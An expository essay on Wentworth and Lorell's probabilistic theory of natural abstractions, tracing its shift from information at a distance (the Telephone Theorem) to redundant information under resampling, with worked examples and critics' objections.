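# Abstraction as information at a distance and as redundant information: how one definition became the other

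## What counts as an abstraction here, and the tools for defining one

To abstract is to describe a thing by a few of its properties and leave out the rest. A street map of New York shows which streets meet and omits the potholes. Since 2020 John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people want of them), has tried to use probability theory to work out which properties are worth keeping. David Lorell later joined him. They have published most of the work as posts on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and its content belongs more to probability theory and the philosophy of concepts than to AI. Their central definition has changed. Wentworth first looked for the information about one part of a system that still matters to parts far away, and he and Lorell now look for information that many parts of the system each carry. The newer idea grew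 out of the older one, and the two are closer than they sound.

### A box of gas

When a box of gas has reached equilibrium, a physicist can describe it by its temperature and pressure and ignore where the molecules are. Wentworth's essay *Public Static* (June 2020) describes such a gas at two levels. The low-level model contains every molecule, the forces between molecules and a probability distribution over their starting arrangement. The high-level model contains only the temperature, the number of particles and the volume, which together predict other large-scale measurements such as pressure. One of the essay's hypothetical examples is a cubic metre of gas at 12 torr and 110 kelvin. By the ideal gas law, that box holds about 10²⁴ molecules. The high-level model describes the whole gas with three numbers, while the low-level model needs six for each molecule (three for position, three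 for velocity).

*The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, August 2021) explains the choice of energy, number of molecules and volume by how the gas behaves, not by what physicists find convenient. Molecules collide chaotically, so a tiny uncertainty about their positions grows with every collision until earlier knowledge of positions is useless. The three quantities stay fixed throughout. Only what stays fixed helps with long-range prediction, so an observer with other interests could not do equally well by keeping quantities that change. If someone discovered another conserved quantity, it would have a claim to a place on the list.

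The answer does depend on the words "long-range". To predict what a single molecule will do a picosecond from now, one should keep its position and velocity and can ignore the temperature. So a definition has to specify what the summary is for, which is hard. *Public Static* starts with the obvious attempt, which is to choose a set of queries, meaning statements about the low-level system whose probabilities one wants to know. A high-level model is then good if every query has the same probability given the model as given the full low-level state, and the best such model keeps exactly the information the queries need.

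This works well for the gas when the queries are large-scale measurements. But Wentworth noticed that in his other examples, including the street map, he had chosen whatever queries the map happened to contain information about. He rightly called this "cheating", because by that rule anything is a good map of anything. For example, a list of the heights of every millionth molecule is a perfect model of the gas if the queries are only about the heights of those molecules. To exclude that list, the definition has to base the choice of queries on something in the system, and Wentworth proposed using distance.

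### The tools, with two bent coins

Defining "the information that matters far away" precisely takes a few ideas from probability and information theory, and one small example can illustrate nearly all of them. A bag holds two bent coins that look alike. One lands heads nine times in ten, and the other lands tails nine times in ten. Someone draws a coin without looking and flips it twice.

A **random variable** is a quantity with a probability attached to each value it might take. The example has three random variables, the coin Λ and the two flips X₁ and X₂. In the general theory, X₁, ..., Xₙ are the *chunks* into which someone has divided a system. A chunk might be a single flip, or it might be a cubic centimetre of gas, in which case the value of that one variable gives the positions and velocities of all the molecules.

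**Entropy** measures uncertainty in bits, H(X) = −Σ P[x] log₂ P[x]. When we don't know which coin is being flipped, the first flip comes up heads half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. **Conditional entropy**, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. Knowing the coin makes the flip fairly predictable, so H(X₁|Λ) is only 0.47 bits. Conditional entropy is zero exactly when X determines Y, so it measures how far Y is from being a function of X.

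**Mutual information**, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the number of bits that one variable carries about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. The coin and the first flip share 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The two flips match 82 per cent of the time and share only 0.32 bits, because each gives only indirect evidence about the other.

The first flip helps predict the second only by giving evidence about which coin is in play, so it is no help to someone who already knows the coin. This is **conditional independence**, written P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]. Wentworth and Lorell's usual example is many rolls of a die with unknown bias, where the rolls give information about one another only until the bias is known.

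Λ is also an example of a **latent variable**, a variable that a modeller adds to a distribution over other variables to explain or summarise them. The modeller adds it by specifying P[Λ|X], the probability of each value of Λ given the chunks, which leaves the distribution of the chunks unchanged. Two modellers can therefore agree on that distribution and still use different latents. Suppose a second modeller has never heard of bent coins and believes that the first flip is fair and that the second repeats it with probability 0.82. Both modellers then make the same predictions about every pair of flips. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) traces this kind of indeterminacy to the philosopher W. V. Quine and asks when one modeller can be sure that her latent is a function of the other's, whatever the other's turns out to be. The first modeller can't be sure of this for the coin in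 the bag. The second modeller can use X₁ itself as a latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, and one flip isn't enough to tell for certain which coin it was.

A **graphical model** is a diagram with one node per variable and arrows for direct dependence. The coins have arrows from Λ to X₁ and from Λ to X₂, and none between the flips. A distribution satisfies the diagram if it factors accordingly, as a product with one term for each variable given the variables whose arrows point into it:

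P[Λ, X₁, X₂] = P[Λ] · P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ].

An arrow permits a dependence but does not require one. Wentworth and Lorell stress this because it has the odd-looking consequence that variables that are all independent of one another satisfy every diagram one can draw over them. Only missing arrows constrain the variables. A system is *local* when each variable has direct links to only a few neighbours. Such systems appear to exist in physics, since an influence can reach a distant object only by passing through what lies between.

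A **Markov blanket** in such a diagram is a set of variables that separates the rest into two sides, so that given the values in the set, the variables on one side are independent of those on the other. For the two flips, the coin alone is a blanket. *The Telephone Theorem* gives the physical example of a box that is closed at one time and opened at another. The inside can affect the outside only through the walls or through the state of the contents at the moments of closing and opening, so the walls and the contents' state at those two moments together form the blanket. A blanket therefore need not be a surface in space. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth explains "far away" using blankets nested one inside another. This gives a meaning to moving farther out, but it can't distinguish three units of distance from ten, as his interviewer Daniel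 Filan pointed out and Wentworth agreed.

The **data processing inequality** is I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B) for any chain A → B → C, in which C depends on A only through B. C never carries more information about A than B does, so no later step working only from B can recover what B has lost about A. The coin example can be read as the chain X₁ → Λ → X₂, and it satisfies the inequality because the flips share 0.32 bits with each other while each shares 0.53 bits with the coin.

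There remains the matter of conditions that hold only nearly, which in the physical world means almost all of them. The **Kullback–Leibler divergence**

D(P‖Q) = Σ P[x] log₂ (P[x] / Q[x])

is the average penalty, in bits, for using the distribution Q when the truth is P, and it is zero only when the two coincide. To measure how badly a condition fails, write down the distribution that would result if the condition held and take the divergence from the true one. Suppose someone assumes that the flips are independent. On that assumption two heads, two tails and the two mixed outcomes each have probability 0.25, while the true probabilities are 0.41 for two heads, 0.41 for two tails and 0.09 for each mixed outcome. The divergence is 0.32 bits, exactly the mutual information between the flips, and the agreement is no accident: mutual information *is* the divergence from independence. Wentworth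 and Lorell adopt this as their general notion of error. A distribution satisfies a diagram to within ε if the divergence is at most ε bits. When the condition is that X determines Y, they show, the same recipe reduces to H(Y|X) ≤ ε.

By these measures, the bent coins satisfy only one of the two conditions for an abstraction. Λ makes the flips independent with no error, but the error in determining Λ from a single flip is 0.47 bits, nearly half of the total information in Λ. In Wentworth and Lorell's example of a gas at equilibrium, the temperature satisfies both conditions, because widely separated chunks of the gas are independent given the temperature and one can measure the temperature in any chunk. They call a variable that satisfies both conditions, exactly or to within a stated error, a *natural latent*.

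### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Definitions of this sort matter to Wentworth because of a conjecture he set out in April 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He proposes that for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system. His example in the AXRP interview is a water bottle, which contains roughly a mole of particles (about 6 × 10²³). Six numbers fix its position and orientation, and a movable lid adds at most six more. He also proposes that these summaries are the concepts people use when they think and speak, and that a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, learn approximately the same summaries. He considers the claims about physical systems and human concepts empirical. He expects the claim about convergence between minds to be partly provable as theorems, though he told AXRP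 in 2022 that his mathematics did not yet deal with agents explicitly.

Wentworth's favourite argument for shared concepts concerns how children learn words. The number of possible rules for sorting one-megabyte pictures into "apple" and "not apple" is two to the power of two to the power of several million. A learner who began with no preference among those rules would need an unthinkable number of labelled pictures, but a baby needs only one or two. It seems hard to deny, then, that the baby already has a short list of candidate concepts when it learns the word. This falls well short of establishing the hypothesis, though, because a list shared among human babies could come from human brains as easily as from the structure of apples. Agreement between very different minds would be stronger evidence, and Wentworth and Lorell point to findings that separately trained neural networks develop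 similar internal representations.

Others reject the idea outright, as the title of the post *Abstractions are not Natural* suggests. The post cites an earlier piece which holds that natural abstractions depend on the observer. In the gas example, someone whose instruments could follow single molecules might have good reason to divide the box differently. Wentworth could reply that chaos would soon make those readings worthless to that observer too. That answers anyone who cares about the distant future of the gas, but not someone who cares about the next picosecond, so much depends on whether "far away" can be defined by the system's structure, independently of anyone's purposes.

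### From 2020 to 2025

In early 2020 Wentworth published *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, whose title is the definition, and in June *Public Static* gave it a tidier form. *The Telephone Theorem*, in August 2021, described which information can survive a long passage through a system. In February 2022 he started again from redundancy, the idea that one can learn the same abstract fact in many different places, and argued that it leads back to information at a distance. A December 2022 post on "minimal latents" looked for the smallest variable that makes the chunks independent. In March 2023 *Natural Abstractions*, a review by three other researchers, supplied formal proofs for several of his results, including the Telephone Theorem, and criticised the whole programme. Two months later he proposed *The Lightcone Theorem* as a better foundation than the Telephone Theorem, on which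 he had relied for about a year and a half. *Natural Latents: The Math*, in December 2023, introduced a framework that handles approximation, and described the earlier work's inability to do so as a major gap. Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 paper rebuilt the theory around translation between two agents' concepts and dropped distance from its assumptions.

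## Abstraction as information that is relevant far away

When someone types "4+3" into a computer, the processor adds the numbers by switching voltages in patches of silicon. More than a few microns away, the exact voltages make no difference, and only the two numbers and their sum matter. Wentworth begins *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* with this example and adds others. An astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat every other star as a point, because at that distance only a star's total mass and the location of its centre of mass matter. A driver going from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the Los Angeles end of the trip knowing only which highway he will arrive on and roughly when.

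### The 2020 definition

Start with variables X₁, ..., Xₙ and, for each Xᵢ, a set of variables that count as nearby. Wentworth leaves the choice of this set to the application. It might come from positions in space or time, or from a Markov blanket around Xᵢ. Call everything outside the set X_far. A function f(Xᵢ) is a good summary of Xᵢ if

P[X_far | Xᵢ] = P[X_far | f(Xᵢ)],

so that a person who knows only the summary makes the same predictions about distant variables as a person who knows Xᵢ completely.

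Keeping all of Xᵢ satisfies this trivially, so the interesting summary is the smallest one. We get it by merging any two values of Xᵢ that lead to the same predictions about everything far away. Each merged group then corresponds to one set of predictions, so the smallest summary of the value x is the distribution P[X_far | Xᵢ = x]. Wentworth points out that this summary contains the least possible information but may not be the easiest to compute. For a star, the total mass and centre of mass are much easier to work with than a probability distribution over the rest of the galaxy.

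The nearby variables do not appear in the formula, which means the modeller averages over them. Wentworth considered instead keeping whatever could matter under some circumstances. For example, if a program returns one of two variables depending on a switch, each variable matters for only one setting of the switch. He chose averaging because it fits his examples. Someone asking whether one voltage affects the answer to 4+3, for instance, is happy to average over the likely voltages of the neighbouring wires.

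Averaging can lose information, though. Suppose two neighbouring bits are independent and fair, and a distant variable equals 1 exactly when they differ. Either bit alone carries no information about the distant variable, so the definition allows an empty summary for each, even though the two together determine it. Treating the pair as one chunk fixes this case, so the summaries depend on how the modeller divides the system. In a large noisy system the loss may be tolerable. If a distant variable depends on whether the sum of a hundred such bits is odd, a single unknown bit makes the other ninety-nine useless for predicting it, and information of that kind is unlikely to travel far.

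So far the summary only has to support prediction. A planner also needs to know what would happen if he changed something, and for this Wentworth gives a second version of the definition. It uses the notation do(Xᵢ = x) from the theory of causation, which means that somebody sets Xᵢ to x from outside instead of observing that it has that value. Let S be any set of far-away variables, and now let X_far stand for the other far-away variables. The summary f must satisfy

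P[X_far | do(Xᵢ = x), do(X_S = s)] = P[X_far | do(Xᵢ = x′), do(X_S = s)]

whenever f(x) = f(x′), for every choice of S and s. In the road trip, Xᵢ is the route through San Francisco and f(Xᵢ) is the highway and the time of arrival. Any two routes with the same f must have the same effects in Los Angeles, and this has to hold whatever route the driver might pick at that end. Wentworth also suggests combining the two versions, so that the summary supports changes to far-away variables whether the modeller has observed Xᵢ or set it.

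The predictive and interventional versions can disagree, as the two bent coins show if each flip counts as far away from the other. Seeing the first flip land heads is evidence about the coin and so about the second flip, so the predictive summary has to include the first flip. Placing the coin on the table heads up is not evidence about the coin or the second flip, so the interventional summary of the first flip is empty. The modeller who had never heard of bent coins and thought that the second flip tends to repeat the first would include the first flip in both summaries, since on his theory setting it affects the second. The two modellers assign the same probabilities to every pair of observed flips, so the interventional version must also depend on which variables cause which. The Telephone Theorem uses only the predictive version.

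One reader of the 2020 post asked about leaks, meaning cases where a normally reliable summary fails, and gave the example of row hammer, a fault in memory chips. Repeatedly reading one row of cells disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and can flip the bits they store. This is most serious for the interventional version, because its condition covers every setting, including the harmful pattern of reads that an attacker can choose deliberately. Ordinary programs almost never produce that pattern, so averaging over what is likely, as the predictive condition does, hides nearly all of the problem. Strictly, the predictive condition also fails by a tiny amount, since the 2020 definition is an exact equation with no tolerance for error.

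### Billiards and circuits

In a talk for Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions*, Wentworth applied the definition to billiard balls and electronic circuits. His slides, titled *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, give detailed states as long lists of decimals, and then the gas law PV = nRT, which uses none of those decimals. A later post, *Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator*, argues that for a gas that behaves like billiard balls, even a superintelligence could in practice do no better than track the energy and otherwise spread its probability as evenly as the energy allows.

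The slides also list the singular values of a covariance matrix, which records how each variable in one part of a system varies with each variable in another part. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate patterns. Each pattern pairs a weighted sum of the variables in the first part with a weighted sum of those in the second, and its singular value measures how strongly the two sums vary together. If one part affects the other only through two such sums, only two singular values differ from zero. Wentworth's list begins 598,000, 121, 0.191, 0.00103 and 0.0002. The first value is nearly 5,000 times the second, and the second is more than 600 times the third, so one or two pairs of sums account for almost all of the covariance.

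His slides also compare the singular vectors (the weights in those sums) for parts 1 and 2 with those for parts 2 and 3. This comparison is sensible because Wentworth's definition requires a single summary of part 2 that works for everything far from it.

The singular values are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Covariance detects only linear relationships, and it depends on units. Recording one part in kilometres instead of millimetres makes its covariances a million times smaller without changing the information. A quantity that varies very little but passes from one part to the other almost without noise could have a tiny singular value and still carry many bits. So the list shows that a few numbers capture nearly all the joint variation in one simulated system, but those numbers may not capture nearly all the information.

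Wentworth wanted a program that could take any simulation and return its abstractions. For large systems, the program cannot simply store the probability of every arrangement of the parts. If one part of a chair has a hundred patches of wood with ten possible states each, that takes 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Wentworth had a method that worked for linear systems and hoped to extend it to chaotic ones by treating each small region as roughly linear. But a chaotic trajectory leaves any small region, travels far away and comes back. Its behaviour outside the region determines which information disappears, so studying the region alone cannot reveal this. Leon Lang, Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner note in *Natural Abstractions* that the linear approach did not work.

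### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth replaced it with a result he had already found and set aside. He had worked out when information passes from one variable to another without loss, but decided that the answer was useless for uncertain systems because it involved only deterministic relationships. Two and a half months later, while looking at a diagram of nested Markov blankets, he realised that the loss of information has to slow down eventually, and that his earlier result describes the point where it stops.

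*The Telephone Theorem* takes its name from the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Its physical example is a hot toaster whose temperature someone tries to measure from across the room. M₀ is the state of the toaster, and M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on are the states of successive layers of air around it. Heat has to pass through each layer to reach the next, so each layer is a Markov blanket between everything inside it and everything outside, and the variables form a chain M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → .... The air gets cooler with distance, but an observer who knows how fast the temperature drops can correct for this, so the cooling alone destroys no information. Random air currents do destroy information, because no one can correct for them.

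By the data processing inequality, I(M₀;Mₙ) never increases as n grows. It is also never negative, so if it starts out finite, it must approach a limit, which may be zero. Information about M₀ therefore eventually stops being lost, or is lost more and more slowly.

Suppose each player copies a fair bit but accidentally flips it one time in ten. After n steps, the last player's bit agrees with the original with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2. An error rate of one flip in a million falls between this case and perfect copying. The table gives the information, in bits, that remains about the original.

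| Steps | One flip in ten | One flip in a million | Perfect copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.989 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000 | 0.013 | 1 |

The 0.53 and 0.32 bits are the same as for the bent coins, because which way a coin is bent is also one bit, and a flip is a copy of that bit that is wrong one time in ten.

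To see what perfect conservation requires, look at the loss in a single step. One can count the information that Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ jointly carry about M₀ by starting with either variable. Starting with Mₙ gives I(M₀;Mₙ) and nothing more, because Mₙ₊₁ depends on M₀ only through Mₙ. Starting with Mₙ₊₁ gives I(M₀;Mₙ₊₁) plus whatever Mₙ adds. The two totals have to agree, so

I(M₀;Mₙ) − I(M₀;Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀;Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁).

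The right-hand side is what someone who already has the later message would gain by seeing the earlier one. It equals the average, over pairs of messages that occur together, of the divergence

D( P[M₀ | Mₙ] ‖ P[M₀ | Mₙ₊₁] ).

The distribution P[M₀ | Mₙ], called the *posterior*, describes what a person should believe about the original message after seeing message n. So the information lost in one step equals the average penalty for using the later posterior in place of the earlier one.

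A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It follows that, for variables with finitely many values, I(M₀;Mₙ) = I(M₀;Mₙ₊₁) if and only if P[M₀ | mₙ] = P[M₀ | mₙ₊₁] for every pair of values mₙ, mₙ₊₁ that occur together with positive probability. Lang proves this lemma in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*.

The step from the lemma to a deterministic constraint is short. Let f(Mₙ) be the posterior over M₀ after seeing Mₙ, and let g(Mₙ₊₁) be the posterior after seeing Mₙ₊₁. If the step loses nothing, the lemma gives

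f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1.

Also, M₀ is independent of Mₙ given f(Mₙ), because all values of Mₙ with the same f lead to the same beliefs about M₀. The converse holds too. Suppose f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1, for any f and g, and f(Mₙ) contains everything that Mₙ reveals about M₀. Then Mₙ₊₁ also contains all of that information, because g(Mₙ₊₁) does. By the data processing inequality it can't contain more, so Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ contain the same amount of information about M₀.

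In the children's game, the length of the message might be such a constraint. If every player passes on a word of the same length as the one they heard, the last word is as long as the first, even if the letters have changed. Wentworth says that in the long run information either survives perfectly or disappears completely, though he allows for some leeway at the start. For example, if the first player flips the bit one time in ten and everyone after that copies perfectly, the first player's version survives perfectly but carries only 0.53 bits of information about the original.

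Lang's lemma applies to a step that loses no information, but most chains only approach that state. In *Natural Abstractions*, Lang, Chan and Jenner address this case by proving that the posteriors P[M₀ | Mₙ] converge in probability to a limiting random variable as n grows, meaning that the chance of the posterior being more than any fixed distance from its limit goes to zero.

### How much the theorem adds

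A comment on *The Telephone Theorem*, labeled an uncharitable summary, objects that the mathematics is close to a tautology. If f is just the posterior, the commenter argues, half of the theorem means only that to predict M₀ from Mₙ one should keep whatever Mₙ implies about M₀. The other half means that information loss can't continue forever. The commenter guesses that Wentworth really wants to replace the posterior with something like an average, a temperature or a volume, but the commenter sees no general method for finding such quantities.

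The commenter is right about the proof, but the theorem suggests a way of searching, which is where Wentworth saw its value. Computing the posterior over M₀ from a distant Mₙ means adding up the effects of everything in between. Looking for functions f and g with f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) means solving equations about two adjacent layers, which is often much easier. For the bit with one flip in ten, either value can turn into either value, so f(0) must equal both g(0) and g(1), and so must f(1). Every constraint is therefore a constant, and since all the steps are the same, checking one is enough to show that nothing about the original bit survives over many steps. For a box of gas, the same sort of search finds energy. The search can still miss information that survives through constraints that hold only approximately at each layer and become exact only as the number of copies grows.

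Lang, Chan and Jenner raise a more damaging objection in *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, the appendix to their review. They explain that the Telephone Theorem does not imply that the summary is low-dimensional, although Wentworth had written that by the theorem distant parts of a system interact only through "some relatively low-dimensional summary". The theorem also holds for a chain in which every layer copies the last one perfectly, so that all the information survives and the summary is as large as the original. Wentworth had also described his claim about low-dimensional summaries as "basically proven", apart from some details such as the dimension, which is the part that makes the claim interesting. He later conceded that he had been overexcited. His intuitions from physics had led him to treat "deterministic constraint" as if it implied "few dimensions", and he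 came to doubt that it does so in general. The evidence for low dimension therefore comes from examples like the water bottle and simulations like the one in his slides.

The word "deterministic" can also mislead, because the constraint f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) may hold with probability zero at every step. The bit that flips one time in ten is an example. After ten steps, a player should give probability 0.554 to the original being whatever he heard, and after eleven steps, 0.543. The posteriors approach fifty-fifty as n grows, but neighbouring ones are never equal, whichever flips occur.

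### Far from what, and in which direction

The same commenter noticed that the theorem runs in the opposite direction from the definition it was supposed to support. The 2020 definition summarises a nearby thing by keeping the information relevant to everything far away. In the theorem, f summarises the distant layer Mₙ and is used to predict the single fixed variable M₀. In the toaster example, f(Mₙ) is the information in the distant air that helps predict the toaster's temperature. Under the definition, the summary would instead be the information about the toaster that is relevant to the distant air and everything else at that distance. Mutual information is symmetric, so the number of bits is the same in both directions, but the summaries are different objects. The commenter doubted that the theorem justifies discarding information about nearby things when the aim is to predict many different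 things far away.

Part of this is easy to repair. We can summarise a value x of M₀ by the predictions it gives about layer n, P[Mₙ | M₀ = x]. If two values of M₀ give the same predictions about layer n, they also give the same predictions about every later layer, because later layers depend on M₀ only through layer n. So the smallest summary of M₀ can only shrink or stay the same as n grows, and if M₀ has finitely many values, it stops shrinking after finitely many steps. The remaining summary works for every receiver farther along that chain, but it may not work for a receiver in another direction, which is on a different chain.

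The information that survives can be completely different depending on the direction in which the blankets are nested. If the blankets are snapshots of a sealed, insulated box of gas at successive times, then the energy, the volume and the number of molecules all survive. If they are successive shells of space around the box, very little survives, not even the number of molecules, because the walls let almost nothing through. Lang, Chan and Jenner point out this dependence on the choice of blankets in *Natural Abstractions*. Wentworth presents the freedom to choose as a strength, because the theorem applies to any nested sequence.

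He is right that it applies to each, but the natural abstraction hypothesis needs more than this, because two minds that cared about different directions could end up with different summaries of the same box. In a part of the 2021 post that he marked as unfinished, Wentworth also suggested that all the natural abstractions in an environment fit together into a single "global ontology", of which each agent knows some part. That would solve this problem if it were true, but the Telephone Theorem doesn't prove it. Wentworth often appeals to the fact that physical influences are local, but that doesn't prove it either, since both sequences of blankets around the box are consistent with locality. He arrived at a summary meant to serve every sequence of blankets at once only in 2022, when he started from redundancy.

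### Distances short of infinity

A remaining problem is that the theorem describes a limit, while people use concepts at ordinary distances. *Natural Abstractions* gives the example of a rotating gear. Its rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise will have wiped out that information in another galaxy or by the heat death of the universe. If only information that survives in the limit counted as an abstraction, the gear's speed would not be one, and neither would most of what people talk about.

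In the limit, the bit with one flip in a million disappears as completely as the bit with one flip in ten. But between ten and a thousand steps away, the slow bit is nearly intact and the fast one carries less than a hundredth of a bit, so a sensible observer there would keep only the slow bit. As distance grows, the total information in the two bits falls quickly from two bits to one, stays level for a long time and then falls again. Lang, Chan and Jenner suggest looking for abstractions at such plateaus, and ask whether real systems have clearly separate levels or pass smoothly from one to the next.

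Exact definitions rule out the observer's sensible choice to drop the bit. Under the 2020 definition, a player ten steps away counts as far from the original, but his predictions still differ slightly depending on whether the bit started as 0 or 1 (0.554 against 0.446). Because the condition P[X_far | Xᵢ] = P[X_far | f(Xᵢ)] allows no error, the summary must keep the whole bit at ten steps and at every finite distance beyond, even though dropping it at ten steps would lose only 0.008 bits of information about X_far.

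Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was more critical in 2023 after long discussions with Wentworth. He liked the idea of starting from the conserved quantities of a gas, and he hoped that some weaker kind of conservation would account for concepts like "window" and "tree". But the laws of physics do not conserve windows, and there are only finitely many of them. He mostly criticized Wentworth's later work on redundancy, where he found that the mathematics needed infinitely many variables. He similarly objected that the Telephone Theorem applies only in the infinite case, and that its result there is not the limit of anything sensible about finite cases.

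That is too strong for one half of the theorem. The losses at successive steps can't add up to more than the entropy of M₀, so if the original message is one bit, at most nine steps can each lose more than a tenth of a bit, however long the chain is. By the formula for the loss, the average divergence between neighbouring posteriors is a tenth of a bit or less at all the other steps. This result holds for finite chains, and the infinite one is its limit. Soares has a strong case on the half that mattered to him, because the bound doesn't identify *which* quantity changes slowly or guarantee that it is simple enough to be anyone's concept of a window.

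Wentworth largely accepted the criticism. He told Soares that their discussions took place when he was most optimistic about how widely his mathematics applied, and that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations. He replied to Lang, Chan and Jenner that finite approximations were clearly the right goal, and that he had spent the past couple of months on them. He defended the roughness of his earlier proofs by saying that he had not yet known the best way to handle approximation, and he saw little point in polishing a formalism he expected to replace.

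## From distance to redundancy: information that survives resampling

Looking only for quantities that neighbouring layers share exactly can miss information that travels any distance. Wentworth gives an example in *The Telephone Theorem*, under the heading "The Big Loophole". Someone cuts two pieces of string to the length of an original piece and throws the original away. She repeats this with each new piece, so the number of strings doubles at every layer. Every cut adds an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, say a millimetre.

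A string in layer k comes at the end of k cuts, so its error variance is kσ². By layer 20 it is typically off by 4.5 millimetres, and the error grows without limit. The average length of a layer does much better. The 2ᵏ new errors in layer k largely cancel, so they add only σ²/2ᵏ to the variance of the average. The total,

σ²(1/2 + 1/4 + ... + 1/2ᵏ) = σ²(1 − 1/2ᵏ),

never reaches σ². Averaging the million or so strings of layer 20 gives the original length to within about a millimetre, and so would averaging layer 1,000. Someone who measures a whole layer, however distant, learns at least as much as someone who measures one of the first two copies.

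Because every string has a fresh error, only a constant is exactly equal in two adjacent layers. The averages of layers 20 and 21 differ by about 0.0007 millimetres and the gap keeps shrinking, so the constraint that carries the information holds exactly only in the limit. Wentworth suspected that every constraint of this kind comes from averaging independent errors, but he had no proof.

Branching can also preserve the whispered bit, which was nearly lost after ten players when each flipped it one time in ten. If each player passes it on to two others at the same flip rate, the correlation between the original bit and the average of a layer levels off at about 0.66. If each player flips it one time in five, the correlation still falls to zero, so branching preserves the correlation only when there are enough copies to offset the noise.

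### Redrawing one part at a time

In February 2022 Wentworth started from information that is copied in many places. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* he argues that "pencil" is a good concept because someone can learn from any of a great many pencils that pencils have a graphite core, and can then apply this to all the others. To turn this into a definition, he imagines deleting one of many human genomes and filling the gap with a guess based on the rest. The guess matches the other genomes wherever they all agree, and where one in ten has a mutation, it has that mutation with a probability of about one in ten. The result is a plausible human genome without whatever was peculiar to that person.

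In general, start with values X^0 for all the variables, drawn from their joint distribution. At each step, pick one variable at random, throw away its value, and draw a new one from

P[X_i | all the other variables],

leaving the others as they are. Call the values after t steps X^t, and the values after an arbitrarily long time X^∞. The redundant information is whatever X^∞ still tells us about X^0, and its amount is I(X^0; X^∞). As in the Telephone Theorem, the smallest summary F(X^0) that keeps all of it is a distribution, here P[X^∞ | X^0].

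The redrawing happens only in a calculation, and the number of steps has nothing to do with physical time. Statisticians use nearly the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw examples from distributions too complicated to sample directly. They want the calculation to lose all trace of its starting point quickly, so that the examples are representative, whereas Wentworth is interested in whatever it loses slowly. Because the procedures are so similar, he can draw on decades of practical experience with such calculations, which he thinks makes up for some of the gaps in his proofs.

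Wentworth's physical example is a spinning gear. Someone picks out patches a few nanometres across, with about a hundred atoms in each, and records the atoms' positions and velocities. Wentworth says that any one patch gives a reasonably precise estimate of the gear's rotation speed, which is too optimistic for patches this small. In iron at room temperature, heat gives each atom a random velocity of about 200 metres per second in any given direction, and averaging over a hundred atoms reduces this only to about 20. The rim of a gear with a radius of five centimetres, turning a thousand times a minute, moves at about 5 metres per second. But a large number of patches together determine the speed closely. If someone deletes one patch, the others still fix the speed and the new values for the missing patch centre on it, so resampling conserves the rotation.

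### What two variables keep

Wentworth's simplest example has two variables, a fair coin flip and a written record of how it landed. If the record is always right, we can discard either variable and recover it from the other, so one bit survives any number of redraws. If the record is wrong one time in ten, each redraw copies the remaining variable with a one-in-ten chance of error, and the errors accumulate as in the game of telephone. If we redraw the two variables in turn, only 0.008 bits of information about the starting pair remain after eleven redraws.

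For any system with finitely many possible states, we can work out exactly what information survives resampling. We draw a dot for every state that has positive probability and join two dots if their states differ in only one variable. Resampling moves along these lines and eventually reaches every state connected to the starting one, so the only information that survives is which connected group the process started in. With a perfect record of a coin flip, there are only two possible states, heads with "H" and tails with "T". They differ in both variables, so no line joins them, and the bit survives. With an unreliable record, all four combinations are possible and the lines connect them, so nothing survives.

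Some information that survives resampling does not look redundant. Suppose two people each flip a fair coin and a third person notes whether the flips matched. Any two of these variables determine the third, so redrawing one given the others always restores its old value, and two bits survive. But any two of the variables are independent, so seeing one does not help in guessing another. Resampling one variable at a time identifies information that remains after the loss of any single part. This is a weaker requirement than being able to read the information from each part, as one can with temperature in a gas.

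### Many variables or many rounds

So a finite system in which every combination of values is possible eventually loses all information about its initial state. Wentworth acknowledges this, but points out that the time this takes often grows exponentially with the number of variables, so resampling a large system can preserve much of that information for as long as anyone could run the calculation.

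The bent coins show how long information can survive resampling. With only two flips of the same coin, redrawing the flips soon destroys the evidence about which coin it was. With a hundred flips, there will be around 90 heads or around 10, and the evidence is lost only if the count moves from one range to the other. Each redraw changes at most one flip, so the count would have to pass through exactly 50, which has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁴. Even in a trillion redraws, the chance of reaching 50 heads is at most about five in a trillion.

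Continuous quantities fade much faster. Wentworth considers a stick of length L and n independent measurements of it, each with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. In each round he redraws L given all the measurements, and then redraws all the measurements given L. The new L differs from the old average by about σ/√n, because that is the uncertainty in an average of n measurements. The new average differs from the new L by about σ/√n as well, so the average moves by about σ√(2/n) per round. These shifts are random and partly cancel, so after T rounds the average has moved by about σ√(2T/n). If we leave out L and redraw the measurements one at a time, the average moves by about as much for every n redraws.

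With measurements accurate to a millimetre, the typical drift in millimetres is as follows.

| Rounds | 100 measurements | 10,000 measurements | 1,000,000 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.014 | 0.0014 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
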